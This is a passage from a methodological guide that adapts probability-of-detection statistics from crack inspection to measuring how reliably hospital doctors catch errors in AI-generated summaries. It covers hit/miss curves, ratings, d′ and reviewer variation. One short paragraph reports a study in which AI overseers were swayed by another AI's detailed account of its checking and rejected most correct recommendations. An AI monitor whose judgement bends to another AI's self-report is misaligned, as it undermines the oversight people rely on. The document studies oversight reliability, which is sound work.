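Software estimates c together with α and β. To decide whether the data justify the extra parameter, the Department compares the drop in deviance with 3.84, the value Kompanets and colleagues used. A curve with a ceiling can still have a 90% limit. If the doctors skimmed only 5% of summaries, c would be 95% and the true limit would be 3.4 minutes.

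In a small trial, the test will usually miss a ceiling. With nine items per level and a true ceiling of 88%, the third parameter would lower the deviance by only about 2 on average. The easiest items provide a simpler check. The doctors have a 3% chance of missing two or more of the 18 errors in the 1-minute and 2-minute summaries on the original curve without skimming, compared with 71% with the 88% ceiling. The hospital should therefore suspect a ceiling after two such misses, even if the test does not detect one. The study by Zhou and colleagues gave reason to expect a ceiling in AI review, so organisers should include enough easy items to detect it.

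### Reviewers who guess

Guessing has the opposite effect and holds up the low end of the curve. With f as the false alarm rate, as in the earlier correction for lucky guesses, the chance of a report is

p = f + (1 − f)/(1 + exp(−(α − βx)))

This is the Department of Defense's three-parameter curve, with f as its floor. The hospital can use its sound summaries to measure f separately and compare the result with the software's estimate of the floor.

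Suppose again that the hospital counts mere suspicion as a catch and that the false alarm rate is 20%. A two-parameter fit to a very large trial would then put the 50% limit at 27 minutes, although the doctors actually see half of the errors only up to 18 minutes. The 90% limit would rise much less, from 5.0 to 5.6 minutes.

Lucky catches can also make good reviewers look unreliable. The Department of Defense describes inspectors who reported many very small cracks. Fitting a symmetric curve to those hits lowered the curve for large cracks too. Some inspectors got 90% limits of more than an inch, although they had missed none of the 12 flaws longer than about 0.15 inches. A doctor who guesses well on the hardest summaries could get a misleadingly poor limit for the same reason, so the hospital should compare the fitted curve with the raw shares caught for the easiest and hardest summaries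 before it trusts the limit.

### Results that give no usable limit

When the catch rate hardly falls as difficulty rises, β is close to zero. The formula for the 90% limit divides by β, so a small change in the data can then move the limit from seconds to days. In the running example, β is about four times its standard error, comfortably above zero. When β isn't clearly above zero, the problem is probably the difficulty scale, and fitting a different curve won't fix it. The minutes may not measure what makes errors hard to catch, or the labels may be too noisy.

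The opposite problem is a perfect split between catches and misses. Suppose the doctors catch every error up to 8 minutes and miss every error from 16 minutes up. A steeper curve always fits these results better, so the likelihood has no peak and the search for α and β never converges. Some programs stop with a warning, while others report a huge β with an even larger standard error. The drop probably lies between 8 and 16 minutes, but the trial gives no information about its shape. *Gonogo* can still calculate likelihood-ratio bounds in such cases, after adjusting the log-likelihood. Adding items between 8 and 16 minutes would be better, because some catches and misses would then overlap.

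Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022), in *Modern Design and Analysis For Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Studies*, ran extensive simulations of hit/miss trials and warn that the estimates may not exist or may be badly biased when there are too few results, too little overlap between hits and misses (near-perfect separation), or too uneven a split between them.

Finally, the fitted curve may cross 90% while its lower bound never does. With only four items per level, the typical lower bound for the hospital's doctors is 87% at 1 minute, the easiest level in the test. Software may extend the curve to summaries that take a few seconds to check and report a 90/95 limit there, but the hospital has tested no such summaries. The hospital should report that the trial established no 90/95 limit, which does not show that the doctors are poor reviewers.

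### People watching for an aid that gets worse

Researchers have fitted this kind of curve to results from people supervising an automated aid, although the task differed from reviewing a single piece of output. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid to look for scratches on smartphone screens. During training, the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, without announcement. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable. Each person completed 12 scenarios, with 100 outputs in the main phase of each.

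The researchers recorded whether each participant had pressed the button after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 outputs. They fitted a logistic mixed model, which is a logit curve with a separate upward or downward adjustment for each person. The horizontal axis is the loss of reliability, and the threshold is the loss at which the chance of a button press reaches 50%.

| Outputs seen | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
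|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in percentage points, aid initially 75% reliable | 18.2 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Threshold in percentage points, aid initially 90% reliable | 15.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

People raised the alarm at a smaller loss when they had watched for longer. After 80 and 100 outputs, they needed a larger loss if the aid had started out more reliable. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as chance.

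The thresholds after 20 outputs are extrapolations, since no participant experienced a loss of more than 10 points. The threshold of 2.5 points also partly reflects false alarms. The model's intercept implies that a typical participant had a 31% chance of pressing the button within 100 outputs from the 75% aid even if nothing had changed. With the earlier correction for lucky guesses, a 50% report rate means that only about 27% of participants had really noticed a loss. For the 90% aid, the chance of a false report was 9%.

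The choice of a 50% threshold also affects which aid requires the larger loss. On the same fitted curves, a 90% chance of a report after 100 outputs requires a loss of 9.6 points for the 75% aid and 8.9 points for the 90% aid. This reverses the order found at 50%, because the curve for the more reliable aid starts lower but rises more steeply, though the difference is small and may be due to chance. The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. After adjusting for the person, the model treats the five readings from one scenario as separate results, but someone who has pressed the button by output 40 automatically counts as having pressed it by output 60.

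These participants had to notice a change in the error rate by adding up evidence over many outputs. A doctor who reviews a summary has to find an error in that one document, and reading other summaries doesn't reveal it. A doctor might be good at one task and bad at the other, for example by correcting every wrong dose without noticing that wrong doses have become twice as common. The thresholds therefore give no estimate of a 90% limit for review, but the same design could test whether a hospital's doctors would notice that a new version of the model makes more mistakes.

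## Using ratings instead of yes-or-no results

In hit/miss analysis, a doctor who almost reports a flawed summary counts as a miss, the same as a doctor who suspects nothing. The hospital could record the difference by asking doctors to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they suspect an error. They should give the rating before they accept or reject the summary, because a doctor who has just accepted it may pick a low number to match that decision.

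Signal-response analysis turns such ratings into a detection curve. Inspection engineers call this method "â versus a" (a-hat versus a), where a is a crack's size and â is the strength of the signal it produces.

### From ratings to a detection curve

The analyst plots the ratings of the flawed items against difficulty and fits a straight line:

rating = b₀ + b₁x + error

As before, x is the base-2 logarithm of the minutes. Individual ratings scatter around the line, and the analyst estimates their standard deviation, s. The organisers then set a threshold T and count every rating above it as a report. If the scatter follows a normal bell curve of the same width at every difficulty, the chance of a report is

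POD(x) = Φ((b₀ + b₁x − T)/s)

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ = 80, b₁ = −9 and s = 15. Flawed summaries get an average rating of 80 when the checking time is 1 minute, and the average falls by 9 points each time the checking time doubles. At 4 minutes, the average is 62. This is 22 points, or 1.47 standard deviations, above a threshold of 40, so doctors report Φ(1.47) = 93% of these summaries.

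This is the probit curve from the previous section, and its limits follow directly from the line:

- 50% limit: x = (T − b₀)/b₁ = (40 − 80)/(−9) = 4.44, or 22 minutes
- 90% limit: x = 4.44 − 1.28 × 15/9 = 2.31, or 5.0 minutes

The doctors only have to be suspicious, so the curve includes lucky guesses. That is why its 50% limit is higher than the 18 minutes on the running example's true curve. The hospital's claim requires doctors to mark and correct the sentence, and a rating can't show whether they did.

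With nine flawed summaries at each level and the Wald method, the typical 90/95 limit is 3.3 minutes for ratings and 2.0 minutes for hit/miss results. Engineers usually advise a smaller sample for graded data because of this gain in precision. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, give an eddy-current example with 40 cracks, in which the 90/95 limit is 27% longer than the 90% limit. They note that 160 cracks would roughly halve the distance between the curve and its lower bound. The signals from cracks of equal length would still vary just as much.

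### Ratings at the ends of the scale

A doctor who rates one summary 100, the top of the scale, can't give a higher rating to a summary with a more obvious error. Instruments have the same problem when a signal reaches the top of the screen or is too weak to distinguish from the background. Statisticians call such values censored, because they know only that the true value lies at or beyond the limit.

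Censored regression treats a rating of 100 as "100 or more", whereas ordinary regression would treat it as an exact measurement. In the likelihood, a rating of 73 contributes the height of the bell curve at 73, while a rating of 100 contributes the area under the curve above 100. On the invented line, about 9% of the ratings for flawed 1-minute summaries are at the top of the scale, and 4% of those for flawed 64-minute summaries are at zero. Treating these ratings as exact would make the line slightly too flat, and the error grows when more ratings are at the ends of the scale.

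The Department of Defense also uses censoring when signals stop rising in a straight line with crack size. In one of its examples, this happened above 1,300, so the analysts recorded those signals only as "more than 1,300". Inspectors were almost certain to detect cracks that large, so the exact readings would have distorted the line without adding anything to the detection curve.

### Sound items and the choice of threshold

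Doctors will be somewhat suspicious of sound summaries too. Inspection engineers call the corresponding signals noise and use their distribution to work out how often an inspector will report a crack that isn't there. Suppose the sound summaries get an average rating of 20, also with a standard deviation of 15. The false alarm rate at a threshold T is then 1 − Φ((T − 20)/15), which is 9% at a threshold of 40 and 25% at a threshold of 30.

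| Minutes for a full expert check | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of flawed summaries | 80 | 71 | 62 | 53 | 44 | 35 | 26 |
| Reported, threshold 40 | >99% | 98% | 93% | 81% | 61% | 37% | 18% |
| Reported, threshold 30 | >99% | >99% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 63% | 39% |

The lower threshold looks much better until the false alarms are counted:

| Threshold | 90% limit | False alarm rate |
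|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 minutes | 2% |
| 40 | 5.0 minutes | 9% |
| 30 | 10.7 minutes | 25% |

The hospital permits a false alarm rate of 10%, which rules out the threshold of 30. If 50 of 1,000 summaries that need 4 minutes each are flawed, lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 catches about three more errors and adds about 150 false alarms. Because any reviewer can extend the 90% limit by lowering the threshold, Xia and colleagues insist that two inspection methods can be compared only at the same false alarm rate.

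The organisers need plenty of sound items to estimate the false call rate. In a Department of Defense example, eight noise readings gave an estimate of 11%. More readings from repeated tests lowered it to about 7% at the same threshold, and the Department considered both rates too high for a useful inspection. If the hospital's doctors report 6 of its 70 sound summaries, the measured rate is 9%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 16%.

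Someone also has to apply the threshold. Automated inspection equipment rejects every part whose signal exceeds it, but a doctor may rate a summary 60 and approve it anyway. The threshold of 40 describes what happens on the ward only if the hospital acts on the ratings, for example by sending every summary rated above 40 to a second doctor. Otherwise, the hospital has to compare ratings with decisions to find the rating above which its doctors actually reject summaries.

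### Sensitivity and response criterion

The signal detection theory that Langer and colleagues proposed for studying oversight has a formula for sensitivity and another for response bias. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average ratings of flawed and sound items, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, which measures bias, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the threshold. Organisers can calculate both without any ratings, from the catch rate H and the false alarm rate F. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

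d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Here z is the reverse of Φ and converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(93%) is about 1.47. A positive c means that the reviewer wants strong evidence before reporting an error, and a negative c means that the reviewer reports readily. For the 4-minute summaries, the calculation is:

| Threshold | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
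| 40 | 93% | 9% | 1.47 | −1.33 | 2.8 | −0.07 |
| 30 | 98% | 25% | 2.13 | −0.67 | 2.8 | −0.73 |

The doctors are equally good at telling flawed summaries from sound ones at both thresholds. They catch more flawed summaries at 30 only because they report more summaries of both kinds.

The same formulas can show a difference between groups of reviewers with the same catch rate. Suppose two groups each catch 80% of errors, but one reports 5% of sound items and the other reports 40%. The first group has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.5, and the second has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.1. If the second group became cautious enough to report only 5% of sound items, its catch rate would fall to 29%.

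*Beyond Accuracy* found an extreme case among AI overseers auditing restaurant recommendations, which came with an account of how another AI had supposedly checked them. As these accounts became more detailed, the overseers' overall catch rate stayed between 99% and 100%. But the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, an increase that an organisation recording only catches would have missed.

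People's criteria shift too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with having no AI help, receiving recommendations lowered the criterion, c, by 0.19, and receiving recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same criterion. A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, so the results don't measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes.

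Training can increase sensitivity. In *Generative AI Literacy Training*, researchers taught intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images, using 50 AI images and only 7 real ones.

Training on a lopsided set of examples could have just taught analysts to answer "AI" more often, so *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports both their sensitivity (how well they distinguished AI content from other content) and their criterion (how readily they answered "AI"). Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion changed by 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

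*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Treating these pooled rates as the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) gives a d′ of only 0.4 and a c of 0.6, which means that whether the advice was right made little difference and that people were reluctant to change their minds.

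The formulas fail when reviewers catch everything, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of items. Nine catches out of nine then become 9.5 out of 10, or 95%. The correction has a large effect with so few items. On the invented line, the true d′ for 1-minute summaries is 4.0, but a perfect score on nine of them would give about 3.0.

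### ROC curves at each level of difficulty

Ratings from a single test give many points on an ROC curve, which plots catches against false alarms, because each level of the scale can serve as a threshold (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026). If the ratings of flawed and sound items both follow bell curves of equal width, the area under the ROC curve can be converted to sensitivity with the formula d′ = √2 × z(area). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion for AI models. In the EduPanel experiment, the area for the experts' agreement ratings was 0.77, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

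The Department of Defense advises against using ROC curves for inspection. Engineers developed them during the Second World War to assess how well radio receivers identified enemy aircraft, and they didn't need to know how detection varied with aircraft size. In crack inspection, the main question is how detection varies with crack size. Small and large cracks produce different signals, so there is no single distribution of signals from which to draw the curve.

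Organisers can meet this objection by drawing a separate ROC curve for each level of difficulty. On the invented line, the results are:

| Minutes for a full expert check | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

If the hospital pooled all seven levels, the area would be 0.88, which seems good but hides the fact that the doctors were nearly guessing at the 64-minute level. The same doctors would score 0.99 on a test limited to the three easiest levels and 0.75 on one limited to the three hardest.

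These figures assume that sound summaries get the same ratings at every difficulty. Doctors may instead grow more suspicious of long, complicated summaries, whether or not they contain an error. If the average rating of sound summaries rose by one point with each doubling, it would reach 26 at 64 minutes, the same as the average for flawed ones. With a threshold of 40, doctors would still report 18% of the flawed summaries at that level, but also 18% of the sound ones. The organisers therefore need sound summaries at every level.

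The Department also objects that an ROC curve doesn't account for how common flaws are, and separate curves don't solve this problem. In its example, inspectors examine 10,000 parts, of which 30 are defective. They detect 90% of the defects and correctly pass 90% of the sound parts. They make 27 true detections and 997 false calls, so fewer than 3% of the parts they report as defective actually are.

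### Ratings are not voltages

The regression treats a step from 10 to 20 in the ratings as the same increase in suspicion as a step from 80 to 90, which may not be true. Ratings are ordinal, so a higher number indicates more suspicion, but the distances between numbers may mean little.

People also use scales differently. One doctor may give sound summaries 10 and flawed ones 90, while a colleague gives them 5 and 30. Both separate the two perfectly, but with a threshold of 40, the colleague catches none of the flawed summaries. Answers at the exact midpoint are also a problem because they favor neither choice. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, people judged videos on a slider from certainly real to certainly fake, and the researchers randomly assigned midpoint answers to real or fake.

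The scatter may vary with difficulty as well. If ratings of flawed 4-minute summaries really have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 15, doctors report 86% of them at a threshold of 40, and not 93%. An analyst who used the average scatter for all levels would wrongly support the hospital's claim. Unequal scatter also makes d′ depend on the threshold. With 20 for flawed summaries and 15 for sound ones, d′ is 2.4 at a threshold of 40 and 2.3 at 30, although the doctors' ability is the same. A modified measure corrects for this by using the ratio of the two standard deviations, r = 15/20:

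dₐ = √(2/(1 + r²)) × (z(H) − r z(F))

It gives 2.4 at both thresholds.

A more serious problem arises if doctors either find an error or notice nothing at all. Suppose they rate a summary about 90 when they find the error and about 20 when they don't, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case, and that they find errors at the rates on the running example's true curve. Any threshold from 35 to 70 then separates the two groups almost perfectly, so the true 90% limit is 5.0 minutes at all of them. But a straight line fitted to these ratings passes through values that hardly any doctor gives, and the supposed scatter is 25 points. In a very large trial, signal-response analysis would give these results:

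| Threshold | True 90% limit | 90% limit from signal-response analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.0 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| 50 | 5.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 70 | 5.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

This pattern is quite likely for factual errors in text, because a doctor who has checked a wrong dose against the patient's record has little reason to be unsure.

Inspection researchers have also rejected signal-response analysis where a person's judgement comes between the signal and the decision. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with human inspectors who looked for cracks in ultrasonic images of a stainless steel weld. Such welds produce a lot of noise, and inspectors recognise cracks by their pattern as well as by the strength of the signal. Signal-response analysis would have required fewer test pieces, but the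 researchers chose hit/miss analysis because signal strength alone would have left out the inspectors' judgement.

A suspicion rating includes the reviewer's judgement, but it isn't the final decision. It may also be a poor guide to whether the reviewer has missed something, as with the programmers who missed defects in code but were confident about it.

### Checking the ratings before trusting the curve

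The Department of Defense lists four conditions for a valid analysis: the model must fit the trend, the scatter must be constant, the errors must be independent, and they must follow a normal distribution. It warns that software may draw a detection curve even when the conditions fail, and that the curve will be wrong. Analysts can look for most failures in a few plots:

| Plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|
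| Ratings of flawed items against difficulty | The points follow a bend instead of a line |
| Distances from the line against difficulty | The spread widens or narrows |
| Histogram of ratings at each level | Two humps, or piles at 0, 50 and 100 |
| Distances from the line in the order of review | Ratings drift as the doctor tires or learns |
| Ratings of sound items against difficulty | The average rises or falls |

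Some failed assumptions are easy to repair. In *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves*, Le Gratiet, Browne and colleagues (2016) simulated 100 inspections of tubes in nuclear steam generators. The signal did not rise in a straight line with the depth of the wear, so they transformed it until it did, and transformed the threshold in the same way. Tests then gave no clear evidence of changing scatter or dependent errors, but one of two tests cast some doubt on whether the errors followed a bell curve.

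They therefore repeated the analysis without assuming a bell curve. For each depth, they took the predicted signal, added each of the 100 observed distances from the line in turn, and counted how many results exceeded the threshold. The 90% limit stayed at 0.30 mm, and the 90/95 limit changed only from 0.31 to 0.305 mm. This method still requires the scatter to be the same everywhere, so it wouldn't work for ratings with two humps, whose spread is greatest where doctors find about half of the errors.

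In that case the hospital can fall back on hit/miss analysis by recording only whether each rating exceeds the threshold. The Department's software has a function for this conversion, although converting discards much of the information in the ratings. In the two-hump example, hit/miss analysis would recover the correct limit of 5.0 minutes. It is also a useful check when the plots look fine, because a large gap between its curve and the regression's suggests that the regression's assumptions are wrong.

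An ordinal model keeps more of the information. The analyst sorts the ratings into a few ordered categories, such as 0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100, and fits

ln(P(rating above category k)/P(rating in category k or below)) = αₖ − βx

Each boundary between categories gets its own α, so the model uses only the order of the ratings and doesn't assume that the categories are equally spaced. It assumes that β is the same at every boundary, which the analyst can check by fitting a separate hit/miss curve at each one.

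Before the trial, the hospital should decide which threshold it will use and which warning signs will lead it to abandon the regression. Because the hospital's claim requires doctors to correct the error, the main result should still be the hit/miss analysis of those corrections. The ratings should serve as extra evidence about how suspicion falls as summaries get harder to check.

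## Allowing for differences between reviewers and between errors

In the hospital's trial, each flawed summary went to a single doctor. Summaries with known errors are expensive to make, so the hospital would get more results from each one by showing it to several doctors. If four doctors review the same 100 flawed summaries, the hospital has 400 results, but these contain less information than results from 400 different summaries would. An analysis that ignores this will usually give a 90/95 limit that is too high, and the hospital may then trust its doctors with summaries that are too hard for them.

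### Why 400 reviews are not 400 separate results

In the extreme case, every doctor catches the same 80 errors and misses the same 20. The second, third and fourth doctors add nothing to the first one's results, so the hospital in effect has only 100 results. As AFGROW explains, inspecting one crack repeatedly gives information about the chance of finding that crack, but not about how much cracks differ.

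Usually doctors agree only in part, and they also differ in skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 100 summaries are equally difficult and doctors catch 80% of the errors overall. If a catch counts as 1 and a miss as 0, a single result has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Say that 40% of this variance comes from differences between errors, 10% from differences between doctors, and 50% from everything else. The variance of the measured catch rate is then

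0.064/100 + 0.016/4 + 0.080/400 = 0.0048

The standard error is the square root of this, or 7 percentage points. With 400 independent reviews it would be 2 points, so these 400 give about as much precision as 33 independent ones. Differences between the doctors account for only a tenth of the variance in individual results, but they cause most of the uncertainty because there are only four doctors. Adding summaries wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from this source.

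Correcting for clustering, which allows for results that come in related groups, can overturn a finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports that a result about planted defects no longer held after this correction.

### Separating the sources of variation

In a crossed design, every reviewer sees every item, so an analyst can separate differences between reviewers from differences between errors. Xia and colleagues do this in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies*. They treat each inspection's limit, the flaw that the inspector would only just detect, as a sum:

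limit = mean + error effect + reviewer effect + combination effect + chance

An inspector finds a crack if it is deeper than the limit, whereas a doctor catches an error if the summary's difficulty on the hospital's scale is below the limit.

| Term | Meaning at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Mean | The limit for an average doctor and an average error |
| Error effect | An error is easier or harder for everyone to catch than the checking time suggests |
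| Reviewer effect | A doctor is better or worse than average at catching errors |
| Combination effect | A heart specialist spots a wrong heart drug that equally good colleagues miss |
| Chance | A doctor catches an error on Monday but would have missed it on Friday |

The analyst assumes that each effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its standard deviation in the same units as the horizontal axis.

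Analysts can separate the combination effect from chance only if reviewers see some items twice. Radiology researchers face the same problem, and *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) notes that repeat readings are uncommon because of their cost. Without repeat readings, analysts have to combine chance and the most specific combination effect into one term.

### Five inspectors and 105 simulated cracks

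Xia and colleagues simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks, up to three per image. The cracks varied in depth, width, orientation and position. Five inspectors viewed all the images twice, about a week apart and in a new random order each time, which gave 1,050 results. Two of the inspectors were inexperienced and received training first.

In an early attempt, each inspector chose how to convert the X-rays' roughly 65,000 grey levels to the 256 that a screen could show, and the inspectors missed far more cracks. The researchers had to repeat the viewings, and everyone used a controlled conversion in the final trial.

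The researchers then fitted the model with Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a broad initial range of plausible values. They chose this method partly because the usual approximations may be inaccurate with so few inspectors. Their estimates are in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) of crack depth, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Term | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of the variance |
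|---|---|---|---|
| Mean limit | 33.4 | 27.0–42.5 | |
| Standard deviation between cracks | 14.9 | 11.3–20.2 | 91% |
| Standard deviation between inspectors | 4.1 | 1.6–16.1 | 7% |
| Standard deviation between combinations | 0.8 | 0.0–2.4 | Under 1% |
| Standard deviation due to chance | 2.1 | 1.2–3.6 | 2% |

Differences between cracks account for nearly all the variation, mainly because depth is a poor guide to how visible a crack is on an X-ray. Narrow cracks were harder to see than wide ones of the same depth, as were cracks in thick parts of the weld. Tilting the beam by a few degrees can remove a very narrow crack's signal entirely. The model has only depth on its horizontal axis, so the error effect includes all these other influences on visibility. A hospital with a poor scale of difficulty would get a large error effect for the same reason.

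The inspectors differed less, but still by enough to matter. The best and worst estimates in the trial were roughly 6 microns apart. The trial had only five inspectors, so the spread among inspectors in general is uncertain.

### Two very different 90% limits

On a bell curve, 90% of values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If chance were the only source of variation, the 90% limit would be

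33.4 + 1.28 × 2.1 = 36 microns

This is the limit for an average inspector looking at an average crack. For a randomly chosen inspector and crack, all four sources count. Their combined standard deviation is √(14.9² + 4.1² + 0.8² + 2.1²) = 15.6, so the limit is

33.4 + 1.28 × 15.6 = 53 microns

An inspection schedule needs the second figure, because nobody can arrange for every crack to be average.

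The average also hides large differences between cracks of the same depth. On these estimates, a 53-micron crack has a 90% chance of detection on average. But the chance is above 90% for 87% of pairings of crack and inspector, and below 10% for 7% of them. Most of the missed cracks are ones that the same inspector would miss again.

A hospital that shows each summary to several doctors can add an error effect eᵢ and a reviewer effect rⱼ to its own curve:

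ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βx + eᵢ + rⱼ

This is a mixed model, like the one Tan and colleagues fitted. Its α and β describe an average doctor and an average error, so a 90% limit calculated from them alone corresponds to the 36 microns. The hospital has to average the curve over the estimated effects to get the equivalent of the 53 microns. Suppose errors account for 50% of the variance in the doctors' limits, doctors for 20%, doctor-error combinations for 10% and chance for 20%. Then in the running example, where the average curve crosses 90% at 5 minutes, α and β alone would give a limit of about 10 minutes.

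### What a second reviewer adds

If two inspectors each miss 10% of cracks and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. In Xia and colleagues' model, the second inspector helps much less.

Two inspectors who look at the same crack share its error effect but no other effects, so the correlation between their limits is the cracks' share of the variance, 0.91. At a depth of 53 microns, each inspector misses 10% of cracks, and 7.0% of cracks are missed by both. If one inspector looks twice, the two viewings also share the reviewer and combination effects. The correlation rises to 0.98, and the inspector misses 8.7% of the cracks both times.

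Two inspectors together have a 90% limit of about 50 microns, only 3 microns less than one inspector alone. If their misses were independent, the limit would be 41 microns.

The 7.0% figure depends on how much inspectors differ, which the trial measured poorly. A pair would miss 8% of the cracks that each inspector misses 10% of the time if the standard deviation between inspectors were 1.6 microns, the bottom of the interval, and 3% if it were 16.1 microns, the top.

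The same calculation works for the hospital. The table below gives approximate results for two doctors who follow the invented detection curve and review each summary separately. An error counts as caught if either doctor catches it.

| Errors' share of the variance | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors miss the error, at 5 minutes | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
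| 90% limit for the pair, in minutes | 11.5 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

A hospital that assumed independence would let pairs of doctors review summaries that take up to 11.5 minutes to check. If the errors' share were 91%, as in the X-ray trial, the limit should be 6.2 minutes.

Adding a second doctor also increases false alarms. If each doctor reports 10% of sound summaries, independently of the other, 19% of sound summaries will receive at least one report, nearly twice the rate the hospital permits.

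Organisers can also estimate the value of a second reviewer directly from a crossed trial, without fitting the full model. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors at some difficulty, and r is the correlation between their results, both miss

m² + r m(1 − m)

This formula can help an organisation decide whether its second reviewer should be a person or an AI. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, people and four AI models judged images. The models tended to be right and wrong about the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, but the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, they both miss 3.7% of errors when the correlation is 0.3 and 7.8% when it is 0.75. So an AI may be a more useful second check on a person than on another AI. However, the study's correlations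 cover all the images, not only the fakes, and judging images is different from checking a summary.

The choice of partner may also matter when both reviewers are people. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 sets of mammograms, each read by one of 81 pairs formed from 11 readers. Agreement within a pair averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Some of this range is probably due to chance, because agreement varied more among pairs with fewer cases.

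### Misses that recur and misses that don't

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe asked a related question about a simpler task. Participants looked for a letter T among many Ls, and the researchers showed them every display twice to see whether people who missed a T the first time would miss it again.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of targets missed on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ the share missed both times. If misses happen purely by chance, P₁₂ equals P₁ × P₂. If they always recur, P₁₂ equals the smaller of P₁ and P₂. For mixtures, Li and colleagues assumed that a participant can never find a share d of the targets, and misses some of the others by chance. This gives

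d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

Suppose a doctor misses 20% of errors in each of two reviews and 12% in both. Then d = (0.12 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.4 + 0.12) = 11%, so the doctor cannot find 11% of the errors and has a 10% chance of missing each of the others in a given review.

When the letters were white on plain grey, misses were almost entirely due to chance. The researchers then used letters in various shades on a noisy background that roughly imitated a mammogram. Some misses now recurred, mostly for letters that were faint but still visible.

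They also tried to help people find the letters. A dot that jumped around the screen made no difference, nor did a square that moved over the display in a spiral. Yellow boxes around every letter, both the T and the Ls, did reduce misses, mainly the recurring ones, although people also searched for longer.

A hospital could test the same idea by highlighting every dose and date in a summary. If its doctors keep missing errors because they pass over certain details, highlighting may help more than a second reading. It is less likely to help when a doctor reads an error carefully but doesn't recognise it.

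Li and colleagues tested each person twice, so their results don't show whether a second person would have found the same targets. A target that one doctor misses every time may be obvious to another. Only a crossed trial, in which every reviewer checks every item, can separate errors that are hard for everyone from those that are hard for one person.

### Average, individual and quantile curves

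The same trial can provide several detection curves, and each supports a different claim. The average curve, used in earlier sections, gives the chance that a random reviewer catches a random error. An individual curve gives the chance that one particular reviewer catches a random error.

A quantile curve describes the worse end of the range of detection rates. In Berens and Hovey's example with five types of crack, the average detection rate was 80%, but inspectors found the worst type only 65% of the time. *Quantile POD for nondestructive evaluation with hit–miss data* (Koh and Meeker, 2019) lets the chance of detection vary between cracks and inspectors, and estimates a chosen quantile of it. On a 5% quantile curve, 95% of crack–inspector pairs have at least the stated chance of detection.

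The estimates of Xia and colleagues give these 90% limits:

| Curve | 90% limit in microns |
|---|---|
| Average inspector and average crack | 36 |
| One average inspector, all cracks | 53 |
| Random inspector, all cracks | 53 |
| One inspector worse than 95% of colleagues, all cracks | 59 |
| 5% quantile of all combinations | 61 |

In *Contributions to the design and analysis of nondestructive evaluation experiments*, Koh (2014) demonstrated the method on the "Have Cracks, Will Travel" data and concluded that average and quantile curves can differ considerably. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) warns that an average may not be cautious enough for many applications and suggests a lower quantile.

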